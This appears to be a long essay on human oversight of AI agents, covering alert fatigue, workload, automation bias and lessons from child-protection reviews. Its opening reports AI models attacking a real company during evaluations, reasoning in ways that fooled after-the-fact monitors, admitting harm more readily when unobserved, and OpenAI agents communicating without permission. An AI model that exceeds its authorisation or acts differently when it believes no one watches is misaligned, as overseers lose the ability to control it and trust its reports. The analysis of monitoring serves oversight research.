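The evidence was all in the transcripts, which record what a model writes and does. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents that Anthropic found by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It was published on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI disclosed a breakout by its own models. An AI agent did much of the search, and it missed a set of transcripts from tests that had also had internet access. Staff came across these in August while collecting material for METR, an independent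 evaluator, and found a fourth incident in them. It had happened in January, so the record had existed for about seven months before anyone understood it.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million, roughly 2%, for Claude to review. Claude found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. People could not have read that many transcripts, so the overseers of such systems depend on the filter and on whoever decides what it should look for. The first search failed because it left out some of the tests that had internet access, and reading the transcripts it did cover, however carefully, would not have revealed the omission.

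Anthropic also misread some of what it found. Its July report treated the incidents as closer to operational failures than to bad behaviour by the models, largely because the models repeatedly described the internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. By September the company thought it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what it had written.

It changed its view partly because of experiments in which researchers restarted the models from points in the middle of the transcripts and altered the evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Claude Mythos 5 acknowledge possible harm more often but did not meaningfully change its actions, and it stopped only when given unambiguous proof. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it was allowed to attack. When researchers added clues that nobody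 had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. Better instructions might therefore have prevented some of the harm, but they would have been a poor safeguard against Mythos 5.

Mythos 5's reasoning misled software as well as people. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. Those that block dangerous actions as they happen did so reliably, but those that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because its reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Questioning the model was not much more reliable, since it admitted possible harm more readily when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

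Fresh copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when researchers showed them individual results from the incident without the earlier context. An overseer who has followed a long chain of reasoning might likewise benefit from a colleague who sees only the latest evidence. In Sara's case, however, people needed more of the history, so it might be sensible to ask the colleague for an opinion first and then show her the file.

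Most of this is Anthropic's analysis of its own models, which were running without their usual safeguards. METR's independent investigation may reach different conclusions. Anthropic also had complete transcripts and a team of researchers to study them, and few organisations that buy an AI system will have either.

### What a deployer's overseer can see

The benefits officer who oversees the council's housing benefit agent has a much narrower view, and may see only a summary of the agent's reasoning or none of it. This matters less than it seems, because reasoning based on a misread payslip can still look sound. A screen showing the payslip next to the income the agent calculated would help her more, because she could compare the two without relying on the agent's account.

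Software updates are harder to communicate, because the overseer may not understand the provider's announcements. An engineer would read "Improved extraction of pay data" as a warning that incomes may come out differently, but a benefits officer could reasonably take it as good news. The provider could instead list the kinds of decisions that might change and run a few dozen old claims through the old and new versions. She would immediately understand a result showing that some of last month's approvals had become refusals.

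The officer is also unlikely to hear about problems at other councils. Suppose the agent makes the same mistake in 50 places, and one council reports it on the first day. The provider could warn the other 49, but it may prefer to wait until it is sure of the cause, and companies are reluctant to tell customers about faults they haven't noticed. The officer might then spend three weeks discovering something the provider already suspected. A contract could require the provider to pass on any credible report of wrong decisions within a day, even if it has not yet confirmed the report. Some reports would be false alarms, so the officer would need to know how strong the evidence was. Public disclosure can also help. When Anthropic published its first three incidents, it encouraged other AI companies to search their own records.

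The agent's history is the easiest information to lose, because the officer keeps most of it in her head. Suppose the agent refused 6% of claims before the update and 12% afterwards, and she leaves before anyone has worked out why. Her successor sees 12% in his first month's figures and assumes it is normal. The figure is accurate, and he will be reassured when the next month's is similar.

A good handover would give the officer's successor the refusal rate from the beginning, the date of every update, and the reason for every pause. It should also include the officer's unproven suspicions and any occasion when a manager overruled her. People tend to leave such things out of records, as the courts' final orders left out Surrey's original plans for Sara. Writing all this down takes time that the officer could spend watching the agent, and her successor may never read it. To check whether he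 has, his manager could ask him after a month when she last paused the agent and why.

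## Alert fatigue and workload

The argument's fourth premise is that the overseer notices what matters in the information she receives. A warning can reach her and still do no good if she overlooks it. This can happen for several reasons, which look much the same from outside.

Suppose monitoring software alerts the benefits officer whenever the housing benefit agent makes an unusual decision, and she misses an alert about a misread payslip. If she dismissed it because the last 50 alerts had been false, she has alert fatigue, the decline in attention that follows many false or unimportant warnings. If it was still in her queue when she went home, she was overloaded, and might have read it carefully on a quieter day. She might also have lost vigilance after watching the screen for hours, which happens even without false alarms. Or she might have been fresh and unhurried, but so used to finding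 nothing that she stopped looking too soon. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

A second officer would shorten the queue but wouldn't make the alerts more believable, and alert fatigue mostly calls for better alerts. Breaks help with vigilance, and practice on planted errors can help an officer who rarely sees a real one. A manager who knows only that the officer missed something can't tell which of these remedies to try, and the problems often occur together.

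### More enquiries from a similar number of referrals

Most of the growth in child protection enquiries came after 2010. According to Dickens and colleagues, enquiries more than doubled, from 87,700 in 2010 to 201,200 in 2019, while referrals rose by only 8%, from 603,700 to 650,900. The number of children on a protection plan at the end of the year rose by about a third, from 39,100 to 52,300. Councils therefore made 2.2 enquiries for every child on a plan in 2010 and 3.8 in 2019.

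These ratios compare the same things in both years, so although they are not false-alarm rates, the increase probably means that more enquiries were ending without a plan. Plans may also have become shorter. If more enquiries were ending without a plan, a social worker in 2019 did more enquiries than her predecessor and found serious danger in a smaller share of them, which is how alert fatigue might start.

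The numbers have since levelled off. The Department for Education's *Children in need* (2025) reports 632,830 referrals in the year to March 2025, about 3% fewer than in 2019, and 49,420 children on protection plans at the end of that period. Enquiries were stable in 2023–24 but well above their pre-pandemic level, according to Community Care's *Children’s social care case numbers fell last year, show official figures*.

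In 37% of the referrals in the latest year, staff either took no further action after a first look or assessed the child and found no need for their services. The second group made up 30.8% of referrals, the highest share since the series began in 2013, while the first has fallen since then to 6.5%. The Department for Education thinks that fall is likely due in part to councils now directing some children to other services, such as early help, instead of referring them to children's social care. Staff still have to read the messages about those children. In a freedom-of-information request that Pembrokeshire County Council in Wales published as *Number of Contacts Received by Children's Social Care* (2026), the requester wrote that some councils get between five and ten contacts for each referral. That is weak evidence for a national figure, but staff clearly have more messages to sort than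 the number of referrals suggests.

A referral that leads to nothing may still have been worth making. In the same year, 142,900 referrals (22.6%) came within 12 months of an earlier referral for the same child. Some families' circumstances will have changed, but in other cases staff may have been wrong to close the earlier referral.

### Police notifications and caseloads

The police send more referrals than anyone else. In the year to March 2025 they sent 178,890, about 490 a day, while schools sent 130,050. Police officers commonly notify social care after any domestic abuse incident in a home with children, whether or not they think a child is in danger. Nicky Stanley and colleagues tracked such notifications in *A Stop-Start Response* (2011) and found that most led to no social work help.

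Officers have an incentive to send notifications, because each one takes a few minutes and protects the officer from criticism if the child later comes to harm, while the social worker who receives it does most of the resulting work. Sending fewer would shorten the queue, but it could remove the only sign that incidents are accumulating. Each Prevent referral about the Southport attacker looked fairly weak on its own. It might be better for the police to state in each notification how often they have been to the address before, so that the social worker can tell a fifth visit from a first.

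Caseloads are a problem of overload more than alert fatigue. Children's social workers had an average of about 15 cases each in September 2024, down from about 17 in 2019, according to the Department for Education's workforce statistics. In a 37-hour week, that leaves just under two and a half hours per case, including visits, travel, meetings and records. Some social workers have well above the average, and one with 25 cases could have perfect information about all of them and still get to the urgent one too late.

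Funding cuts explain some of this. Dickens and colleagues cite the National Audit Office's estimate that government funding for English councils fell by 49% in real terms between 2010–11 and 2017–18. Councils protected urgent work such as child protection and cut preventive services, including children's centres. Health visitors and teachers worried about a struggling family then had fewer services to turn to before contacting children's social care.

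### Eileen Munro and the haystack

Eileen Munro, a professor of social policy at the London School of Economics, argues that collecting more data can hide the cases that matter. In the mid-2000s the government was planning a database of every child in England, and wanted agencies to record and share minor concerns to help families early. Munro co-wrote *Children's Databases* (2006), a report for the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator. It warned that gathering information about millions of children with ordinary problems could draw attention away from the far smaller number in serious danger.

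Suppose a council has files on 500 children, of whom 20 are in serious danger. It then starts recording minor concerns and opens 4,500 more files, five of them on children in serious danger. The council now has files on 25 such children, but they make up only one in 200 files, down from one in 25. If staff have time to study only 500 files and choose them at random, they will find two or three of these children, whereas before they found all 20.

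Staff don't choose files at random, and if they could sort them well, the extra files would do little harm. Munro's argument is strongest where nobody can tell a serious file from a minor one without reading it. It also applies only to collecting data on more children, and doesn't count against knowing more about a particular child. The social worker who handled Sara Sharif's bruises in March 2023 needed the police records on Sara's father, while files on a thousand other families would have hindered her.

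In 2010–11, Munro led a government review of child protection and found a similar problem with rules. Individual reforms were often well designed, but together they made managers concentrate on whether staff had complied. The government responded by cutting *Working Together*, its guidance to the agencies, from 390 pages to 97. But Nigel Parton, cited by Dickens and colleagues, found that the shorter version linked to 45 other documents totalling about 3,500 pages.

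### Drug alerts

Hospitals have long used software that warns people too often. When a doctor prescribes a drug on a computer, the system may warn her that the patient is allergic to it or takes another drug that reacts with it, and she can override the warning. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of these alerts in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006) and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of them across the studies.

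These figures don't prove that the doctors were careless. In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (2014), Karen Nanji and colleagues examined about 157,000 alerts, of which clinicians overrode 53%. Reviewers judged about half of a sample of these overrides to be appropriate. The share was 92% for allergy warnings but only 12% for warnings about patients with poor kidney function. Clinicians overrode the two kinds about equally often, so a hospital that looked only at the override rate would have missed this difference.

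*Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue* (2017), by Jessica Ancker and colleagues, tried to separate alert fatigue from overload. Clinicians were about 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received during the same appointment, and they accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats. General workload made no detectable difference, and clinicians did not gradually stop responding to a newly introduced alert. This suggests that the reminders lost their effect because so many told clinicians nothing new, and that seeing fewer patients would not have helped much. But the clinicians weren't randomly assigned to different workloads, so other differences between them may have affected the result.

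### Long watches and rare targets

Attention also fails where there are no false alarms, so alert fatigue can't explain everything people miss. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a dial in small steps and respond when it occasionally took a double step. Although they had no other task, they missed noticeably more double steps after the first half-hour.

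In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for tools in pictures of overlapping objects, a task a little like checking bags at an airport. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The pictures were no harder, but people gave up sooner when they expected to find nothing.

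Some of those misses may have been slips. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let people correct their previous answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared. After pressing "nothing there" dozens of times in a row, people seem to have pressed it again out of habit and noticed the mistake a moment later. But in a study the same year with X-ray images of luggage, Wolfe and colleagues found that the effect persisted, although short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback reduced it.

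Both findings suggest simple ways to help a person who oversees an AI system. An organisation could hold each action for a minute after she approves it, so that she can undo a slip. If her manager plants known errors to check her work, he could also tell her straight away whether she caught them, which would give her practice. But planted errors leave her less time for real ones, and someone has to make sure the planted ones never affect a real claimant.

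Harmful actions by an AI agent may be much rarer than one in a hundred. In *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* (2014), Mitroff and Adam Biggs analysed data from a mobile phone game about airport security. Players missed most of the objects that appeared in fewer than about 0.15% of bags. A person reading 10,000 actions to find ten harmful ones would be looking for something even rarer, at 0.1%.

### Working through 209 alerts

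Software can do the first search for the overseer. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, of which ten are harmful. A detector catches 90% of the harmful actions, or nine, and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,990, or about 200. The overseer gets about 209 alerts, of which nine (4%) are real. She now finds a harmful action in about one of every 23 alerts, instead of one of every 1,000 actions.

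At three minutes each, 209 alerts take nearly ten and a half hours to read. If she has seven hours, she reads 140, about two-thirds of them. If they arrive in random order, she sees about six of the nine real ones. The detector missed one other harmful action, so she misses about four of the ten even if she judges every alert she reads correctly. The 69 unread alerts go into tomorrow's queue. At that rate, she has 345 waiting by the end of a five-day week, about two and a half days' work.

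If she read faster, spending two minutes on each alert, she would get through all 209 and see all nine real ones. That would be better unless hurrying made her miss more than a third of the real ones she would otherwise have recognised.

Better ranking would help without making her hurry. If the detector scored each alert by how dangerous it looked and she started at the top, she would see all nine as long as none fell in the bottom third, which is a modest requirement. She could also start with irreversible actions. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the AI company Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of actions by its customers' agents were irreversible. In this example that would be 80 actions a day, which would take four hours to read. However, reversible actions can also do serious harm, since a claimant wrongly refused benefits may lose her home before the council reverses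 the decision.

Fewer false alarms would also help. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of harmless actions instead of 2%, there would be about 109 alerts, and she could read them all in under five and a half hours. She can keep up as long as the false alarm rate stays below about 1.3%.

This can even justify a detector that misses more harmful actions. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for the software that checks the actions of Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming. A quick filter, which errs on the side of blocking, wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower check then reviewed the flagged actions, which cut the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the share of harmful actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. The table applies these rates to the same 10,000 actions and seven-hour day.

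| Detector | Harmful actions flagged, out of 10 | False alarms | Hours to read every alert | Harmful actions she sees in seven hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 9 | 200 | 10.4 | 6 |
| Half the false alarms | 9 | 100 | 5.4 | 9 |
| Claude Code's quick filter alone | 9.3 | 849 | 42.9 | 1.5 |
| Claude Code's filter and slower check | 8.3 | 40 | 2.4 | 8.3 |

The quick filter misses the fewest harmful actions, but an overseer who relied on it alone would see only one or two of them a day. With the slower check she would see about eight and have most of the afternoon free. The 17% is a rough figure because Anthropic measured it on only 52 real harmful actions. In practice, Claude Code doesn't send most of these alerts to a person. It blocks the action, and the agent looks for another way to do the task. The user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session.

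These figures hold only if she recognises every real alert she reads. If she recognised three in four, roughly the rate Wolfe's results would suggest for targets this rare, she would stop four or five of the ten harmful actions in the original example.

### Approving a coding agent's requests

Until recently, Claude Code by default asked users to approve each command that could change something. These requests are a kind of alert, and nearly all are harmless. Users approve 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

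A high approval rate doesn't show how carefully users read. If 99% of requests were harmless, a user who approved 97% would be refusing too many. Other figures are more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, so they do push back when asked about something that matters to them. But 62% of users have at some point turned off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak of the rival company Cursor likewise write that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated requests. Both companies offer automated checks as the alternative, so they have a reason to stress how badly people do.

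Anthropic also ran an experiment in which it paid 1,053 professional testers to do a coding task and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. About 17% of those who saw it early in the session refused, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

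The drop from 17% to 5% may not reflect alert fatigue, because each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures compare different people. Those who got through 50 requests may have been quick to click from the start. Even early in the session, about five testers in six approved the command, so fatigue during the session can't explain most of the failures. Some testers may have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from their own work. Others may not have recognised the danger, or not have cared much about a project that wasn't theirs. Real users have more to lose, but they also see far more requests, since they spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to a separate study by Anthropic.

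The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89.0%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only six that the check had allowed, so if a person had also reviewed every command and either could have blocked it, the total would have risen to 943 (89.6%).

Real sessions showed a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose which mode to use, and those who approved commands by hand may have been doing riskier work. An AI model also graded the sessions.

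In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for most individual and team plans. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The testers' results may not apply to those reviews, because an engineer who reviews three important changes a day is in a very different position from one who clicks through 200 routine ones. The fourth premise looks false for an overseer who must approve every action. It is much more plausible for one who gets a few dozen well-chosen alerts, though nobody seems to have tested that kind of overseer in the same way.

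### What experienced users do

Experienced users already rely less on manual approval. In a February 2026 study of Claude Code use, Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By around 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work between a user's instruction and the agent stopping), compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

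Anthropic reads this as a change of strategy, in which new users check each step beforehand and experienced ones let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is probably partly right, but an interruption isn't always oversight. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases), and in another 17% they did so because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Someone annoyed at waiting may not notice a dangerous command. Users also have more to interrupt when an agent runs without approvals.

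Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions could direct an overseer's attention to the right place, but only if the agent can detect its own uncertainty. The agent that misread monthly payslips as weekly ones would have detected none, so it would not have asked.

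Among Anthropic's other customers, people had some involvement in 87% of the actions in the simplest tasks but only 67% in the most complex. Approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, so people may be supervising most closely the tasks that need it least.

### How many agents one person can follow

No reliable figure exists for how many AI agents one person can oversee. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer named Kai describes running three or four sessions at once and checking in when he needs to. When the work affects other teams, such as reviewing a colleague's code, he goes back to approving each step. This is one satisfied customer's account, and he may have missed problems without knowing it.

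*Validating Human-Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (2005), by Jacob Crandall and colleagues, gives a simple formula for how many robots one person can handle. It divides the time a robot can safely go without attention by the time each check takes, then adds one. If an agent can work alone for 12 minutes and each check takes three, one person can handle five agents (12 ÷ 3 + 1). After checking the first, she has just enough time to check the other four before the first needs her again.

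For Claude Code, the formula gives very different results for short and long turns. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so if reviewing the result takes another 45 seconds, one person can keep up with two agents. In early 2026, about one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. If checking the result of a turn that long took three minutes, the formula would allow 16 agents. But someone who has just read the results of 15 other tasks may need much longer than three minutes to remember what the sixteenth was for.

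The formula also assumes that the agents need attention one at a time. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell found that it overestimates how many drones one person can control because it ignores the time drones spend waiting for an operator who is busy or hasn't noticed them. Unlike a waiting drone, a faulty AI agent may keep working and make things worse. If a provider's update introduces the same fault into all 16 agents, they will all need the overseer at the same time.

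When there are very many agents, even investigators with plenty of time can't read everything. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined a July 2026 OpenAI evaluation in which about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission. The investigators had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, which they said were often unreliable.

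### Maven and the strike on Minab

The shortage of time is most serious in war. Maven, a US military system built by Palantir, uses AI to help find and select targets. Newsweek reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. For 1,000 targets, that is an average of about 86 seconds each.

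One target every 86 seconds is an average for the whole operation, and no single person had to approve targets at that rate. Twenty teams working in parallel around the clock would each have had nearly half an hour per target. Staff may also have examined many of the targets weeks earlier, but those targets may have changed since, and checking them again takes time.

One strike hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June, The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not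 know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. The two possible explanations, outdated intelligence and ignored warnings, would call for different remedies. If the intelligence was out of date, even a reviewer with an hour to check the target might have approved it, unless she had a newer picture of the building. If staff ignored warnings, it matters how many other warnings they had received that day and how many of those were false. Amodei's statement that a human decides is compatible with either explanation and leaves open how long that person had to look.

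## Misplaced trust in what is being overseen

Suppose the benefits officer has noticed that refusals doubled this week. The argument's fifth premise is that she judges soundly what the rise means. She could go wrong in at least three ways. After a year of good results, she may consider the housing benefit agent reliable and put the rise down to a run of weak claims. The agent's written explanations may mislead her. Or she may dismiss her suspicion of a fault because the provider's engineer, or the agent itself, seems surer than she is.

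An officer who has settled into thinking well of the agent needs someone to make her reconsider. If the agent's explanations are misleading her, she needs evidence from another source, and if she defers too easily, she needs grounds for trusting her own judgement. Serious case reviews contain examples of all three problems, often in the same case.

### Arthur Labinjo-Hughes and Star Hobson

Arthur was six when his father's partner, Emma Tustin, murdered him in Solihull in June 2020. Star was 16 months old when her mother's partner, Savannah Brockhill, murdered her in Keighley, near Bradford, that September. Juries also convicted Arthur's father of manslaughter and Star's mother of causing or allowing her death. The Child Safeguarding Practice Review Panel examined both cases in a national review, *Child Protection in England* (2022).

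Arthur's father had looked after him since early 2019, when police arrested Arthur's mother for killing her partner. Professionals came to see the father as the protective parent. During the first Covid lockdown he and Arthur moved in with Tustin, and in April 2020 Arthur's grandmother told social care that she had seen bruises on his back. A social worker and a family support worker visited the next day, saw a faint bruise, accepted that Arthur had got it while play-fighting with another child, and left without concerns. Relatives had photographs of much more obvious bruising, but these did not lead to a strategy discussion or a medical examination, and Arthur died two months after the visit.

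Star's relatives and their friends contacted social care five times between January and September 2020. Her mother and Brockhill explained the bruises as accidents, and said that the relatives were making trouble because they disapproved of a same-sex relationship. After a report in June, a doctor examined Star and thought an accident could explain her injury. In September her great-grandfather reported more bruises, which a relative had filmed. Social workers visited, accepted the mother's account, concluded that the referral was malicious and closed the case a week before Star died.

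The social workers seem to have let their doubts about the relatives' motives settle the separate question of how a toddler kept getting hurt. Their suspicion had some basis, since people do make false reports about relatives they dislike, and some families do disapprove of same-sex couples. But a bruise on film shows an injury, whatever the person who filmed it thinks of the mother's partner.

In both cases, professionals formed a favourable view early, which made Tustin's and Brockhill's lies easier to believe. The Panel attributed this to too little critical thinking and challenge within and between agencies, not to a few careless individuals. It described Bradford's children's social care as a service in turmoil, where staff could hardly make good decisions.

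### Five warnings, judged one at a time

Warnings that are weak on their own can be strong evidence when someone combines them. Suppose a relative is three times as likely to report bruises when somebody is hurting the child as when nobody is. A social worker who starts with a 5% estimate of the chance of abuse should raise it to about 14% after one report, because odds of 1 to 19 become 3 to 19. After five independent reports, the odds are 243 to 19, or about 93%.

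If she explains each report away before the next one arrives, her estimate goes back to 5% every time and never gets past 14%. She might handle every report reasonably and still be badly wrong about the child.

The numbers are invented, and five reports from one family are not independent, since relatives talk to each other. But even if the five counted as only two independent reports, the chance would be 32%, which is easily enough to justify a closer look.

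The benefits officer could make the same mistake with complaints. People who have lost their benefits have an obvious reason to complain whether or not the decision was right, so she may discount each complaint as it comes in. But their payslips, like the film of Star's bruises, are evidence she can check directly. Even if an angry claimant exaggerates everything else, she can see whether a payslip is marked "monthly".

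She may find this hard with an agent she has trusted for a year, so it would be worth having a colleague spend a few hours reading a month's complaints in one sitting.

### Disguised compliance and professional curiosity

Reviewers already have terms for discussing cases where professionals trusted the wrong person. "Disguised compliance" goes back to Peter Reder, Sylvia Duncan and Moira Gray's *Beyond Blame* (1993), a study of inquiries into child deaths. In 2003 Lord Laming, who led the inquiry into the murder of eight-year-old Victoria Climbié by her great-aunt, called for "respectful uncertainty". He accepted that social workers are not detectives, but thought they should not believe everything a carer told them.

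The term "professional curiosity" came from Laming's phrase and first appeared in the overview of serious case reviews for 2005–07. *Re-envisaging professional curiosity and challenge* (Dickens, Cook and colleagues, 2023) points out that its meaning has shifted. Laming wanted social workers to keep an open mind, whereas reviewers now often expect them to question parents and expose inconsistencies.

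Disguised compliance, in which a parent only pretends to cooperate, is a real danger. But Leigh, Beddoe and Keddell (2020), in *Disguised compliance or undisguised nonsense*, argue that the term is misleading because it does not make social workers any better at telling resistance from compliance. A mother who keeps her appointments and tidies the house may be cooperating or pretending to, and both look the same on the day of the visit. The term can also be unfair to parents, who seem hostile if they object and cunning if they agree.

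A social worker can tell the two apart using evidence that the parent doesn't control, by asking the school what a child is like on Mondays or talking to the child somewhere other than home. In one case that Dickens and colleagues describe, foster carers had sexually abused two young people who were their relatives. Social workers used to talk to the young people at home with the family in the room, and whatever they said got back to the carers. One of the young people had changed how she dressed and ate and had begun to harm herself, but nobody asked her why.

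### Is "lack of curiosity" an explanation?

Dickens and colleagues object that reviewers treat a lack of curiosity as the explanation, when they should go on to ask why an experienced professional did not ask questions. One review concerned the death of a five-week-old baby. The midwife who made the last postnatal visit had eight visits to do that day, with 15 minutes for each. Even a very curious midwife might not have learned much in that time.

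In another case, staff kept away and avoided difficult questions because they were afraid of the family, who had threatened to kill professionals and gone after neighbours who gave evidence against them. In others, staff worried that if they challenged the parents they would lose what access they had to the children. Telling these staff to be more curious would have achieved very little. Visiting in pairs might have helped the frightened staff, and so might regular supervision, in which a manager goes through a case with the social worker and asks what else could explain the facts.

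Hindsight makes the criticism look stronger than it is. One reviewer complained that staff had not rigorously challenged "apparently rational explanations". Dickens and colleagues reply that if the explanations seemed rational, it is unclear why anyone should have challenged them at the time. Staff also hear the opposite advice. In 2021 Isabelle Trowler, England's chief social worker for children, suggested that services should start from trust, because most people want to do the right thing for children most of the time. She is presumably right about most people, but serious case reviews examine the exceptions.

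One mother, whose child had gone into care and later returned to her, told a reviewer that professionals should have been "softer" with her but also "more persistent". A social worker can be friendly on every visit and still ask for the third time to see the child's bedroom. This approach seems better than either trust or suspicion, though it takes more time.

I think the objection is largely right about individuals, but the fifth premise still fails. If good judgement depends on time, safety and supervision, then an organisation that only names someone has not provided for it. A council could write "must show professional curiosity about the agent's decisions" into the benefits officer's job description, but if she has 15 minutes a day for it, she will be in much the same position as the midwife.

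### Deferring to a specialist or a machine

Sometimes a professional judges correctly but defers to someone else. In another case from the same research, a child had been taking a high dose of an addictive medicine for an unusually long time, and professionals suspected that a carer was inventing or causing the illness. The family doctor, the pharmacist and others had reservations about the medicine, but none felt able to object, because a specialist paediatrician had prescribed it.

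Automation bias is a similar deference to a machine. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the largest experiments on it with professional decision-makers. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Beforehand, 528 members of the public had done timed sums and played a game in which they could repay or keep money lent to them. Each professional then chose whom to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs of these people. The professionals earned more if the person they chose had done more sums or repaid more.

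Some professionals chose without help, while others had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told them which one they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals were equally likely to follow either AI, and their oversight did not stop the generic one from discriminating. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, partly because people overrode it to suit their own preferences. Both Germans and Italians tended to prefer people of their own nationality.

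The professionals often rejected the AI's advice. Gaudeul and colleagues report elsewhere that they followed it in 55% of cases. With two applicants to choose from, someone who ignored the advice would agree with it about half the time by chance, and more often if she and the AI valued the same things. In an early summary, the EU Policy Lab (2024), a team within the Commission, said the overseers had largely ignored the AI. A year later, the EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that they followed fair and unfair advice equally. Both descriptions can be true, because the professionals gave the AI's advice a little weight, but no less when it was discriminatory.

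Participants also had a reason to go along with the generic AI. It predicted performance with about 92% accuracy, compared with 85% for the fair one, although the researchers warn that they had no separate data to test this on. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. Some of what looks like automation bias may therefore have been participants doing what they were paid to do.

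Advice can influence people more when nobody has warned them about it. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which participants picked three of five candidates to interview, with advice that researchers had made neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The qualified candidates had equal credentials, but participants' choices came to resemble the bias in the advice. The "AI" giving the advice was simulated and the participants were not choosing real colleagues, so the experiment is weaker evidence about professionals than the Commission's study.

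### Doctors with a language model

Language models may be harder to overrule than a grade on a screen because they give reasons in fluent prose. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested how flawed advice from a language model affects doctors in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), a randomised trial in Pakistan. The 44 doctors had all been trained to use AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each worked through six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. Half got sound advice throughout, while the other half got advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

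Doctors given sound advice scored an average of 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed advice scored 73.3%. This gap understates the harm, because both groups had good advice in three of the six cases. If they did equally well on those, the errors lowered scores by an average of about 23 percentage points on the other three.

The trial was small and used written cases instead of patients. In a clinic, a doctor could examine the patient again or order a blood test, which might expose the error. Still, the participants were qualified, had recently been trained about the weakness that led them astray, and had no obvious reason to want the wrong answer. It is hard to see why a benefits officer with a half-day course would do better when her AI agent explains, in confident and grammatical English, why a claimant earns too much.

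### What the hotline staff had

The study by De-Arteaga and colleagues gives more reason for hope. It looked at call screeners on the child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. In 2016 the county began giving them a score from 1 to 20, based on county records, that estimated the risk of a child later being taken into care. Screeners changed their decisions once they had the tool, so they weren't simply ignoring it. But they resisted the wrong scores, even where overriding one needed a supervisor's approval.

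The screeners' biggest advantage was probably the telephone call. The score came from records, while the screener had also heard what the caller said had happened that day and could look up the family's history. The Commission's researchers deliberately gave their professionals and the AI the same information about each applicant, so an overseer had only her own opinions to check the AI against. The doctors in Qazi's study had their medical knowledge, but no facts about the patient beyond the written case.

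The screeners had also done the job before the tool arrived, and the tool gave them only a number, which is easier to disagree with than a persuasive written argument. These differences are a plausible explanation, but nobody has tested them against each other, and the hotline study compared decisions in ordinary work without randomly assigning the errors. The tool is an older kind of AI, so the results may not carry over to an agent that writes its own case notes.

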